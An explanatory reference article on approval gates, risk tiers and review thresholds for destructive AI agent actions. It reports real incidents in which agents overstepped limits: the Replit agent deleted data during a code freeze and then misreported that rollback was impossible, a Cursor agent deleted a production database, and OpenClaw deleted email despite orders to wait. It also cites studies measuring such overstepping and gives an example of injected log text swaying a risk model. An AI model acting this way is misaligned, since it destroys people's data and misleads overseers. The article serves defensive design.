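# Human approval gates and frozen evidence snapshots for destructive AI agent actions

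## Why destructive agent actions wait for a person

A human approval gate is code that holds an AI agent's proposed action until an authorised person approves it. Engineers put these gates in front of destructive actions, which delete, overwrite or disable something of value, such as erasing a database or shutting down a server. Before deciding, the person reads a frozen evidence snapshot, which is a fixed, timestamped record of the proposed action, the state of the systems it would touch and its expected effects. This is not a standard term, and other writers call much the same thing an intent, an approval packet or decision context.

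### Agents, tool calls and credentials

An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a short structured message that names an operation and its parameters. The surrounding program runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next call. This loop can run for hours. Agents are meant to work without continuous human intervention, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

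An agent needs a credential to act on anything beyond its own machine. The credential is usually a secret key or token, a string of characters that a program sends with each request to prove it is authorized. The service checks the credential and carries out the request if the credential permits it. The service generally cannot tell whether a person, a scheduled script or an AI model wrote the request.

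On Akamai's cloud platform, anyone with the right token can delete a storage volume, a virtual disk that servers attach over the network, by running the single command `linode-cli volumes delete 12345`. Akamai warns in *Delete a volume* that this action is destructive and cannot be undone. The command is the same whether the disk is empty or holds all of a company's customer records.

### Three deletions

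In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a platform where people build apps by describing them. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change the live system. The agent still wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. It then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the app was only a demonstration, but the data were real and Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work.

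*Authorization you build*, a UT Austin computer science lecture, summarizes the Replit case as "the freeze was words; the credentials were real". No code blocked changes during the freeze, and one credential gave access to both the development data and the live data. Nobody saw the exact database change before it ran. Afterwards, the only record was the agent's own account, which was partly wrong. Replit has since dealt with the shared database, and now documents that its agent's sessions connect to a development database, so the agent's changes do not directly modify live data.

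On 24 April 2026, an AI agent was doing a routine job for PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to run their bookings. The agent, which ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, as Leib (2026) recounts in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The volume held the production database, the live data on which customers depended. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups.

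*How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports two details that explain how a staging job reached production: the volume had the same name in both environments, and the agent had found its token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that he had created the token to add and remove web domains and had no idea it could delete anything.

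Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that customers could limit a token to a single project or environment, but concedes that the steps for creating one did not make the right choice obvious and made the broadest kind the easiest to end up with. The token in the file covered the whole account. Railway also had no delay on deletions made through its programming interface (API), which the agent used, although its web dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo the same action. Railway has since added the delay to the API.

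Summer Yue's case is the clearest because she had explicitly asked for the control that was missing. Yue works on AI safety and alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she set OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to work on her email. She told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was far larger and filled the model's context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. To keep running, OpenClaw compressed the session so far, a process called compaction, as Windows Central explains in *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The instruction to wait was lost in the compression.

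Yue saw on her phone what was happening. Screenshots that Willison describes show that she sent four messages in about three minutes, the last "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent went on issuing commands. She ran to the computer and killed the processes there. Goldman describes the loss of the entire inbox, while the OECD's incident entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), reports the loss of hundreds of emails. One command in the screenshots targeted mail older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep, which fits the lower figure better. Yue had no code between the model and the mail account to refuse deletions until she approved them, and no stop control that worked from her phone.

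### Why an instruction is not a gate

All three agents had instructions that should have prevented the deletion, but it happened anyway because their access allowed it.

An instruction in a prompt is text that the model reads alongside everything else in its context. It makes some tool calls more likely and others less likely. It can drop out, as Yue's did. It can also fail to cover the case at hand. The rule that Crane's agent quoted after the event barred destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Taken literally, that rule did not cover a request to a hosting provider. (The agent's "confession", which much of the press coverage quoted, is weak evidence of why it acted. It is more text from the same model, written after the fact in answer to a question.)

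A gate acts after the model has written the tool call and before anything runs. Code checks for a valid approval and blocks the call if there is none, regardless of what is in the model's context or how sensible its reasons sound. Anthropic explains in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that the program enforces permission rules and the model does not. Instructions affect what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows. Crane came to the same view, writing that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

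Instructions are still worth writing. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on harmless chores with a trap in them, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of a company's production credentials. In the paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was authorised to touch, but it overstepped in 17.1% of them when that statement was removed and everything else stayed the same. However, users rarely list everything that is off limits, and the list doesn't help once the agent has lost it.

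The software around the model mattered more in the same experiments. Agents running in OpenHands, a framework that asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% in three more permissive products. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the framework. The products differ in other ways too, so the whole gap can't be attributed to asking, but the results do show that a model that behaves well in one product may behave quite differently in another.

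Newer models still exceed their authorisation. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3, on 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. The test environment deliberately blocked nothing, and the agents went beyond their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. More reasoning effort made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). Agents overstepped more often under ordinary task pressures (23.5%) than when the task contained malicious instructions (17.6%), so filtering out attackers would not prevent most of the overstepping. The tasks reproduce situations in which agents had already gone wrong, and many of the violations did no direct harm, so 19.2% is not an estimate of how often agents take destructive actions in daily use.

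Zhang and colleagues also found that agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% when they did not. This is only a correlation, and the lower rate is still about one run in seven, so letting an agent decide when to ask is a poor substitute for an approval gate. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that system designers or operators decide when an action needs human approval and never delegate that decision to the agent. Its examples of actions that should wait for approval include system resets and the deletion of critical records.

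A gate also has to cover every route to the resource it protects. Anthropic warns that a rule matching the text of a command does not match the same program invoked in another form. In the PocketOS incident, the agent sent its request straight to Railway's API with a general-purpose web tool, so a rule matching Railway's own delete command would have missed it. A companion lecture from UT Austin reduces permission systems to two questions, what the agent can touch and when it must ask. Requiring the agent to ask does little good if it can find a token with full permissions in a stray file. It is safer to give the credential for deletion to the gate and keep it away from the agent.

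Most research systems for running online services are more cautious than this. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined 22 of them in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*. Fourteen only advise a human operator, six investigate with read-only access, and two may make changes within restricted limits.

### Destructive, irreversible, and the choice of when to review

Some destructive actions can be reversed. An action is irreversible when nobody can undo its effects without unreasonable effort or expense, and that depends as much on the environment as on the command. In April 2026, for example, Railway customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard could undo the deletion for two days, but those who deleted one through the API could not undo it at all.

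It is not always clear at the time whether a destructive action can be undone. Crane believed for more than a day that his newest usable backup was three months old. Railway kept off-site disaster copies, and its chief executive told Leib that the company restored the data within 30 minutes of speaking to Crane. By then, rental firms had faced customers at the counter with no record of their bookings, and Crane had spent a day reconstructing reservations from payment histories and calendars. Late recovery doesn't prevent this kind of disruption, and the person responsible can't plan around a recovery option they don't know exists.

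This distinction largely determines whether a person should review an action before or after it happens. Reviewing afterwards takes little effort and doesn't hold up the agent, and it suits work that can be undone, such as an edit to a file under version control. After an irreversible deletion, a review can establish what happened and who was responsible, but it cannot restore the data. A person can also interrupt an action while it is running, but may have very little time to do so, as Yue's three minutes on the phone show. Requiring approval beforehand delays every action, including the many that were fine, so it is best reserved for those where a mistake would be serious and hard to undo.

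### The sequence from proposal to record

The lecture from UT Austin builds its approval mechanism around an exact intent, a human approval, a recheck and a receipt. Spelled out in full, the sequence has seven steps:

1. **Prepare.** The agent writes down the exact operation, target and parameters without running anything.
2. **Classify.** Code assigns the action to a risk tier, which determines whether it runs, waits or is out of the question.
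3. **Freeze the evidence.** The system gathers the facts that bear on the decision and fixes them in a snapshot.
4. **Decide.** A reviewer reads the snapshot and approves or rejects that one action.
5. **Recheck.** Just before execution, code tests whether the facts behind the approval still hold.
6. **Execute.** The gate runs the approved action and nothing else.
7. **Record.** The system stores a receipt of the approval, the action and its observed effects.

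If any step fails, the action does not run. A reviewer not answering counts as a failure, because otherwise the action could run without anyone having approved it.

Consider a constructed example, loosely modelled on PocketOS. An online shop keeps its production system and its staging copy in one account at a hosting provider. Staging stops accepting new releases because the account has reached its storage limit, and an engineer asks an agent to fix the problem. The agent lists the account's storage volumes and finds a 200-gigabyte volume named `shop-data` that is not attached to any staging server. It assumes the volume is left over from an old test and proposes to delete it. The agent's token can read the account but cannot delete anything, so the request goes to the human approval gate.

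The agent may well be right, and deleting the volume would clear the fault, but it has only established that no staging server is using the volume now. A production job might attach the volume once a night, or the volume might hold the only copy of last year's orders. Nobody has checked for a backup, and the provider's API deletes volumes immediately. The engineer asked for a fix to staging but has not approved deleting `shop-data`, so someone now has to decide whether to approve it.

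## Sorting actions by consequence and reversibility

Before anyone looks at the request to delete `shop-data`, the gate assigns the action to a risk tier. Actions in the same tier share one rule: run it, run it and notify someone, ask one person, ask two people, or forbid it. The tier depends mainly on how much damage the action would do if it were a mistake, and on whether anyone could undo it.

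### What determines the tier

Actions can be sorted first by operation, since listing a volume changes nothing but deleting it may destroy the only copy of its data. The parameters matter as much as the operation's name. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) sorts the tool calls of small language-model agents into four tiers, and a narrow read and a bulk export through the same tool can fall into different tiers. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) gives a more destructive example from Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many servers. An agent may be allowed to change how many copies of an application run, but setting the number to zero shuts the application down without any operation called "delete". The proposed policy therefore checks the number and refuses zero.

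An operation's risk also depends on its target and environment. Deleting a cache slows service for a few minutes, while deleting a customer table may close the business. Abdelwahab writes that agents often treat production and staging as the same or misjudge how they differ. The gate should therefore get the target's environment from the provider's records, not from the agent. It should also match the volume by its unique identifier, because volumes in different environments can have the same name.

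An action's consequence also depends on how many objects it affects and how sensitive their contents are. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) rates tools from 1 to 5 by scope, reversibility and data sensitivity, and gives access to sensitive data the same rating as a lasting write. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rates a read-only agent as riskier if the data it can reach are sensitive enough.

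A backup can move a deletion to a lower tier, but only under certain conditions. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) count an action as exactly restorable only if the system has a full record of the earlier state, the person or program responsible can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. The PocketOS deletion met only the first condition. Railway had the data, but Crane could not restore it himself, and the loss had already affected the rental firms.

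Waghmare and Sufi let a backup lower an action's class only if the system has confirmed the copy before the call runs. If the copy fails, the action returns to its original class. In their experiments with text files, restoring the whole saved file erased changes that another writer had made in the meantime. Restoring last night's copy of a live database would likewise discard today's orders.

Finally, the gate can take into account the circumstances of the request. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, part of the Agentic AI Lens, Amazon's guidance for building agents on its cloud, combines an operation's fixed properties with its frequency, time of day, source location and any recent anomalies. For example, if an agent that normally deletes one temporary volume a week suddenly requests thirty deletions at 3 a.m., the request should get closer review. These signals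 are better suited to raising an action's tier than lowering it, because a request made at a normal hour can still name the wrong volume.

Some of these facts will be missing. Waghmare and Sufi put every call their rules don't recognise into the strictest class, and allow a lower class only when the call matches a narrow form known to be safe. Checking a command for dangerous keywords is not enough, because a database query that begins with `SELECT`, the keyword for reading, can still call a function that changes data.

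### Four schemes and where they disagree

UT Austin's course sorts agent actions into five tiers. Agents may read freely and may edit their own working copy. They may also make shared changes that are easy to reverse, such as opening a draft pull request (a proposed code change for others to review), as long as they notify someone. Actions with consequences outside the system, such as sending email or deploying software, need a person's approval of the exact action. Irreversible or destructive actions need two people or a break-glass procedure (an emergency override with stronger identity checks, extra logging and a review afterwards). According to the lecture, "the boundary follows impact, not implementation difficulty", so a one-line command can belong in the top tier.

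AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* uses three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, medium-risk actions run while the operator is kept informed, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. The AWS page on human-in-the-loop decisions, in the same guidance, is stricter and requires one reviewer even for low-risk writes. The three-tier version seems the better choice for small reversible changes, because AWS warns that sending every action to a reviewer leads to rubber-stamp approvals.

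Podala Narasimha sets an agent's permissions by type of operation and environment. Reads and proposals are allowed in every environment. Other changes run freely in development, trigger a notification in staging and need approval in production. Deletions need approval in development and staging, and the agent cannot perform them at all in production. It can still open a pull request proposing the deletion, which a person then decides on through the normal review process. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well this works. The sample rule that enforces the ban covers only two kinds of running application, so an operator would have to extend it to block the deletion of a storage volume.

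*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal et al., 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which a user works alongside an agent that browses the web and runs code. Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible, and the prototype's ActionGuard relies on these labels. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user has to approve it. Scrolling is never irreversible, so it runs without approval. Clicking a button may be irreversible, since a button can open a menu or pay for an order, so a language model determines whether the user needs to approve it.

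Users disagreed about which actions should need approval. In a study with 12 participants, six thought it was unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, because they saw little risk in it. Two found the number of approvals about right, and two preferred more approvals than were strictly needed.

The table applies the four schemes to three actions.

| Proposed action | UT Austin | AWS, three tiers | Podala Narasimha | ActionGuard |
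|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a draft pull request | Run and notify | Run, or run and notify | Run | Depends on the developer's label |
| Delete a staging volume that has a tested backup | Two people or emergency override | Run, or run and notify, if the risk is low enough | Approval | User approves if the label is "always"; model decides if it is "maybe" |
| Delete a production volume that has no backup | Two people or emergency override | Approval | Forbidden | Same as for staging |

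The widest disagreement is over the staging volume. UT Austin lists data deletion in its top tier and makes no exception for backups, so clearing the staging volume could require two people. AWS would let the agent clear it alone if the backup makes the deletion reversible and little depends on the data. This saves a lot of review, but it only works if someone has tested that the backup restores.

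For the production volume, the system can either require human approval for deletions or refuse them outright. A ban doesn't depend on an attentive reviewer, but someone has to carry out legitimate deletions another way, and a hurried engineer may be tempted to lend the agent a credential with broader permissions. Where agents rarely have a good reason to delete production data, a ban causes little disruption and is the safer default.

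### Rules or a model

The easiest way to classify actions is to rely on the tool maker's labels. Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets a tool carry hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". The standard includes a warning against trusting hints from untrusted sources.

Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own classes for 481 tools, and for 118 of them the result differed from their draft label. For 61 tools, the difference determined whether a person would be asked for approval. Following the hints would have skipped approval for 20 tools that needed it under the labels, and required it for 41 that did not. The draft labels can't be assumed correct, though. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 were stricter. Much of the disagreement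 came from different assumptions about outside observers and about who could carry out the recovery, which suggests that a team needs to settle those assumptions before labeling tools. *L3M* (2026) computes each tool's tier from the kinds of effect the tool can have, without using the tool maker's hints.

AWS allows a language model to help assess an action's risk, but deterministic rules, which always give the same output for the same input, have to check that assessment and make the final decision. This is because the model may read the same untrusted text as the agent, and that text can sway it. For example, if a log file contains the line "operations has cleared this volume for deletion", a model that reads the log may rate the deletion as less risky. The line wouldn't affect a rule that only checks whether the volume belongs to production.

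The main objection to fixed rules is that they misclassify commands whose effects depend on context. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a standard command for removing old build files and recompiling a program. What it removes depends on a project file called the Makefile. In one of the paper's two example projects, the command deletes only build files, but in the other it also deletes the source code and the project's history. A rule based only on the command has to treat both cases the same way.

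One test used 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Without any approval step, 71.6% of the tasks ended in harm. CARE, a checker that applies fixed rules and passes unclear cases to a model, barely reduced this, to 69.6%. It helped somewhat more on a broader benchmark where the harm was not always hidden, reducing the rate from 19.7% to 15.0%.

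Models that read only text had the same difficulty. When three specialised safety models replaced the rules, between 62.7% and 94.1% of the hidden-harm tasks still ended in harm. A general-purpose model that read the whole conversation lowered that to 17.6%, but it also blocked 61.8% of the matching tasks with a harmless tool. These approvers lacked information about what the command would do, which a trial execution can supply.

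This is a good argument against trusting a command's text, but a weak one for letting a model set the tier. Unlike `make clean`, the deletion of `shop-data` names one object and does one thing to it, so a rule can classify it well once the gate has looked up the object. A script or build command whose effects the rules cannot determine should get a stricter tier until someone has found out what it does.

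In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) uses a model to estimate how likely an action is to match each of a list of rules, such as "permanently deletes data". Fixed code then decides whether to allow the action, block it or ask for approval. With one-sentence rule definitions, a model called Jev 1.14 detected 89.3% of the hazards but would have interrupted 30.6% of 252 harmless actions. Adding examples and counterexamples to each rule raised detection to 98.2% and reduced needless interruptions to 4.8%.

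Beno works for a company that builds such a gate, and the test used synthetic tool calls that AI models had written and labelled. Beno did not establish how well the models resist deliberate attacks. He cites other work in which carefully chosen, ordinary-looking background details turned correct decisions into errors. Fixed code at the end doesn't answer AWS's objection, because the code acts on a score that untrusted text may have influenced.

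A more robust arrangement lets the model raise the tier but never lower it. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) comes close to this. It applies its rules first, consults an optional model on ambiguous cases and keeps the more severe of the two verdicts. A hostile line in a log can then cause an unnecessary approval request but can't remove a necessary one. ActionGuard gives its model more power, including the power to let a "maybe" action run without human approval. The damage is limited because actions the developer labels "always" never reach the model.

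Grading risk is also harder than deciding whether to stop an action. On Yang's own benchmark of 300 scenarios, AgentTrust with its standard rules returned the correct verdict in 95.0% of cases but the correct risk level in only 73.7%. Errors in the risk level matter for a scheme like UT Austin's, where the level determines whether one or two people must approve an action.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

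It is tempting to let an agent proceed when it is sure and ask when it is in doubt. However, confidence concerns how likely the agent is to be right, while the tier concerns what happens if it is wrong. An agent may be 99% sure that it should rename a draft and 99% sure that it should delete a customer table, and only the deletion needs a person. Waghmare and Sufi treat reversibility and model confidence as separate questions for this reason. (An expected-loss calculation can combine the two, but it still needs an independent estimate of the damage.)

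An agent's confidence also rests on the same beliefs as its proposal. After deleting PocketOS's volume, the agent wrote an account, which Crane published, saying it had guessed that the deletion would be "scoped to staging only" and had not checked. The account is weak evidence, but it describes a common kind of mistake. An agent that wrongly believes a volume belongs to staging will be confident about deleting it, so asking how sure it is won't expose the error the way looking up the volume would.

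If an agent reports that it isn't sure what a volume contains, the gate can move the request to a stricter tier, but it should never move a request to a looser tier because the agent reports high confidence.

### Standing permissions

Reviewers who see the same harmless request every day will want to approve it permanently. AWS calls this a persistent trust grant. A reviewer approves a pattern, and later operations that match it run without further approval. Because reviewers no longer judge each action, they have to consider every action the pattern might match before approving it.

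AWS advises against wildcard grants, which "effectively remove human oversight from an entire class of operations". If an agent has permission to delete any volume, for example, its volume deletions never wait for approval, even though the policy still has a tier for them. A narrower permission might cover only the temporary volumes that one named build job created in staging. AWS recommends tying each grant to a specific command, form of parameters or resource, recording it and making it revocable. Higher-risk operations should either be ineligible for such grants or need fresh confirmation at regular intervals.

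Credentials can have the same effect without anyone intending it: Crane's token for managing web domains was also a standing permission to delete volumes.

A well-bounded permission can justify a lower tier. In *L3M*, a tool drops to the second-lowest tier when a grant limits every kind of effect it can have, even if some of those effects are irreversible. The reasoning is that a person has already limited the possible damage. This is sound as long as the limit covers the total damage across all calls and not just the damage from each call.

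### Small deletions that add up

If an agent can delete up to 100 customer records per request without approval, it can empty the whole table by repeating the request. An agent working through a long clean-up list will do this even if nobody is attacking the system.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe such actions as "individually safe but collectively dangerous". Their approval gate first blocks forbidden actions, then allows those known to be low-risk, and sends everything else to a person. They add separate nested limits, including rate limits and budget caps, because a gate that checks actions one at a time cannot account for their combined effect.

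Podala Narasimha limits how many changes each agent and session may make in a given period, and adds a circuit breaker that stops the agent and hands the problem to a person after repeated failed repairs to the same object, repeated refusals, or a change that doesn't improve the fault it was meant to fix. The example is an agent that keeps restarting an application whose real problem is a database elsewhere, making the outage worse each time.

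An hourly limit of 100 records still allows 2,400 deletions a day, so stopping a slow deletion also requires a limit on the total, such as the share of a table that agents may remove before someone reviews it. Counting requests is not enough, since one request can delete a single record or a whole volume. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* points out that several subagents can together carry out an action that none of them could carry out alone. If each has its own budget, ten agents can delete ten times the intended amount, so the gate should apply the budget to the data and the overall task rather than to each agent.

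Another approach is to score a whole sequence of steps. *POLAR* (2026) searches for actions that would reverse the agent's steps and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. A step with an exact inverse keeps its assigned weight *w*. A step that can only be compensated for gets *w* × (1 − *loss*), where *loss* is what the compensation fails to restore. A step that irreversibly uses something up gets 0. For example, if *w* is 1 and the loss is 0.2, the score is 0.8. The method returns a pass-or-fail gate and the cumulative loss, which shows how much a series of tolerable losses adds up to.

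An agent's earlier actions can also change the tier of a later one. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that moves any call capable of sending data out to the strictest class once the agent has read data in that session, unless every destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded agent runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The rule would have held that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that only separated reads from writes. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it produced only nine more approval requests than the simpler rule's 1,895. All 11 extra catches came from treating a web page request as a possible leak, so the benefit may not carry over to deletions.

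### Classifying the volume deletion

Suppose the online shop's agent tries to delete `shop-data`, a volume that the provider's records show belongs to production. The gate could classify the request from the agent's description or from facts it looks up itself, such as those records.

| Input | As the agent describes it | As the gate finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Delete a volume | Delete a volume, immediately and with no undo |
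| Target | A leftover test volume | `shop-data`, matched by its unique identifier |
| Environment | Staging | Production |
| Amount | One unused volume | One volume of 200 gigabytes |
| Sensitivity | Test data | Unknown, so the gate assumes customer data |
| Backup | Not needed | None confirmed |
| Request-time signals | Routine clean-up | This agent's first request to delete a volume |

AWS's three tiers might let the deletion run with a notification, because the agent's description makes it look like a low-risk clean-up. Podala Narasimha's table would require approval, as it does for every deletion in staging. UT Austin's scheme would require two people. If ActionGuard's developer had labelled volume deletion "always irreversible", ActionGuard would ask the user. If the label were "maybe", a model would decide, possibly after reading the agent's mistaken explanation.

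When the true environment is known, AWS's tiers require approval and Podala Narasimha's table forbids the deletion. The other two results don't change, because those schemes don't use the environment. Considering the environment spares reviewers many requests about staging, but a wrong environment label can send a production deletion to the wrong tier.

The provider could also change the classification. Railway did so after the PocketOS deletion by extending its 48-hour undo to the API, as its *Changelog #0288* (2026) records. If the shop's provider did the same, and the backups survived as long as the volume, the deletion would be reversible for two days and one approver might be enough. That would help only if somebody noticed the loss in time. Somebody would probably notice by the next morning if a production job read the volume every night, but the loss of a volume holding last year's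 orders might go unnoticed until the accounts are due.

The shop's provider offers no such delay. The shop doesn't forbid agents from requesting deletions in production, so the request for `shop-data` goes into the strictest tier that still allows approval.

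## Setting the level of risk at which a person is asked

The request for `shop-data` waits for a person because its risk exceeds the approval threshold the shop has set. Tiers rank actions by how bad a mistake would be, but someone still has to decide which mistakes are bad enough to justify a reviewer's time. Comparing the expected loss from asking with the expected loss from not asking gives a first answer.

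### A rule based on expected loss

The following rule is this reference's own illustration, not an established standard. It uses six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the proposed action is wrong
- *L*, the loss if a wrong action runs
- *d*, the catch rate, or the share of wrong actions that the reviewer rejects
- *c*, the cost of one review, including the delay
- *f*, the share of correct actions that the reviewer rejects by mistake
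- *R*, the cost of one such false rejection

If the action runs without review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If a person reviews it, the company pays *c* every time. A wrong action still gets past the reviewer with probability 1 − *d*, which leaves an expected loss of *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. False rejections add (1 − *p*) × *f* × *R*. Asking is therefore cheaper when

*p* × *L* > *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *R*

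Subtracting *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* from both sides gives the rule:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *R*

The left side is the loss that review can be expected to prevent, and the right side is what review costs.

Suppose that 0.5% of an agent's proposed deletions are wrong, a review costs $20, and reviewers reject 5% of correct requests, with each of those rejections costing $100. The right side then comes to about $25.

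| Loss if the action is wrong | Catch rate | Expected loss prevented | Cost of asking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 80% | $800 | $25 | Ask |
| $200,000 | 20% | $200 | $25 | Ask |
| $500 | 80% | $2 | $25 | Run |
| $500 | 20% | $0.50 | $25 | Run |

The catch rate doesn't change the decision in either case. Even a perfect reviewer would save only $2.50 per request on the $500 action. The catch rate does matter for losses between the two cases. With these numbers, asking is worthwhile when the loss exceeds about $6,200 if reviewers catch 80% of errors, but only when it exceeds about $25,000 if they catch 20%.

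Passing the test means only that asking is better than not asking. With a 20% catch rate, $800 of the original $1,000 expected loss remains after the review. A tested backup or an outright ban may remove far more of that loss.

Published rules are simpler. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) assumes that the person is always right, so an agent should ask whenever its chance of error exceeds the cost of review divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs $20, the agent should ask when its chance of error is above 4% for the $500 loss and above 0.01% for the $200,000 loss.

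*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) allows for an unreliable helper, a senior AI agent that takes over a junior agent's work. If the senior agent is right 80% of the time, a junior agent that has finished its work and is 90% sure of it should not hand over, however few resources the handover would use. This doesn't carry over to an approval gate, where the reviewer can only stop the action. Stopping a correct deletion usually does much less harm than letting a wrong one through, so even a mediocre reviewer can be useful.

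### Inputs that are hard to know

The agent's own estimate of *p* is unreliable. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations, and the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. On average, GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80%, close to the actual 78%, but in individual conditions its estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. These models are well behind today's best, and the tasks were predictions rather than tool calls.

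After training on worked examples, one small model could do the arithmetic. It made the lower-cost choice in all but one case when the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be. When the prompt left out that figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%.

Benchmarks are not much better as a source, because *p* depends heavily on the situation and an average error rate hides where errors cluster. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) reports a simulation of several agents working alongside each other. The same model overstepped in none of 52 runs when the agents' rewards were independent and in all 52 runs of one competitive set-up. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that arrange care for simulated patients. In seven of its harder scenarios, agents reached every required outcome in 52 runs but broke at least one rule each time, and each scenario contained one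 permission that almost all the agents missed.

Zhang and colleagues' agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. That figure is a poor estimate of *p* because it doesn't reflect daily use and it counts whole runs, each with many actions. With *p* at 19.2% and a catch rate of 80%, the rule would send to a person every action with a possible loss above about $160.

The rate of overstepping in that study ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and surrounding software. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 13.5% in one framework and 18.9% in another. Zhang and colleagues also compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether overstepping would cause direct harm. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of the harmful versions and 20.8% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. A team therefore shouldn't assume that the agent will take more care, and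 *p* will fall, as *L* rises.

People also disagree about what counts as an error. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had three AI-simulated reviewers label 125 proposed actions by a coding agent. The cautious reviewer considered 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one 87. Human reviewers may agree more or less than the simulated ones did, but a company still has to define an error before it can count errors.

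The loss is uncertain too, as Crane found when Railway recovered his data. A gate usually has to use the worst case it can't rule out, which for `shop-data` is the loss of the only copy of last year's orders. *p* should also reflect what the gate has already found. The provider's records contradict the agent's description of `shop-data`, so the chance that this request is wrong is far above 0.5%.

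The cost of review and the catch rate are easier to measure, but they depend on each other. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recorded 381 approval prompts that took people 3,414.6 seconds to answer, or about nine seconds each. At $100 an hour, a nine-second review costs 25 cents and a 12-minute review costs $20. Nine seconds hardly leaves time to find out whether a backup exists, so lowering *c* by hurrying reviewers will probably lower *d* as well.

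To estimate *d*, a team can plant known errors among the requests and count how many the reviewer rejects, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. The gate must never execute a planted error, even if the reviewer approves it. Small samples give only a rough estimate. If a reviewer rejects 16 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. Yan's participants who had to approve every action approved 94.1% of the actions their task required, so their false rejection rate was about 6%.

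### Very small chances of very large losses

The rule is least reliable when the potential loss is largest. If an error would lose $200,000 and the person asked catches 80% of errors, asking saves money when more than one action in 6,400 is wrong. To show with 95% confidence that an agent errs less often than that, a team would need to see about 19,000 actions in a row without an error. *Permitted but Unauthorized* notes that ten runs without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to about 26%.

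The problem becomes unmanageable with larger losses. Suppose a deletion could cost $20 million. If one such action in a million is wrong, review prevents an expected loss of $16, which is less than the $25 the review costs. If one in 100,000 is wrong, review prevents $160, and the team should ask. Distinguishing between these two values of *p* would take around 300,000 error-free actions, and few companies will ever make that many deletions of this kind.

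An expected loss is also an average over many repetitions. A large bank may treat a 0.5% chance of losing $200,000 as equivalent to a bill for $1,000. The two are not equivalent for a small company that would go out of business if it lost $200,000, because it would not survive long enough for its losses to average out.

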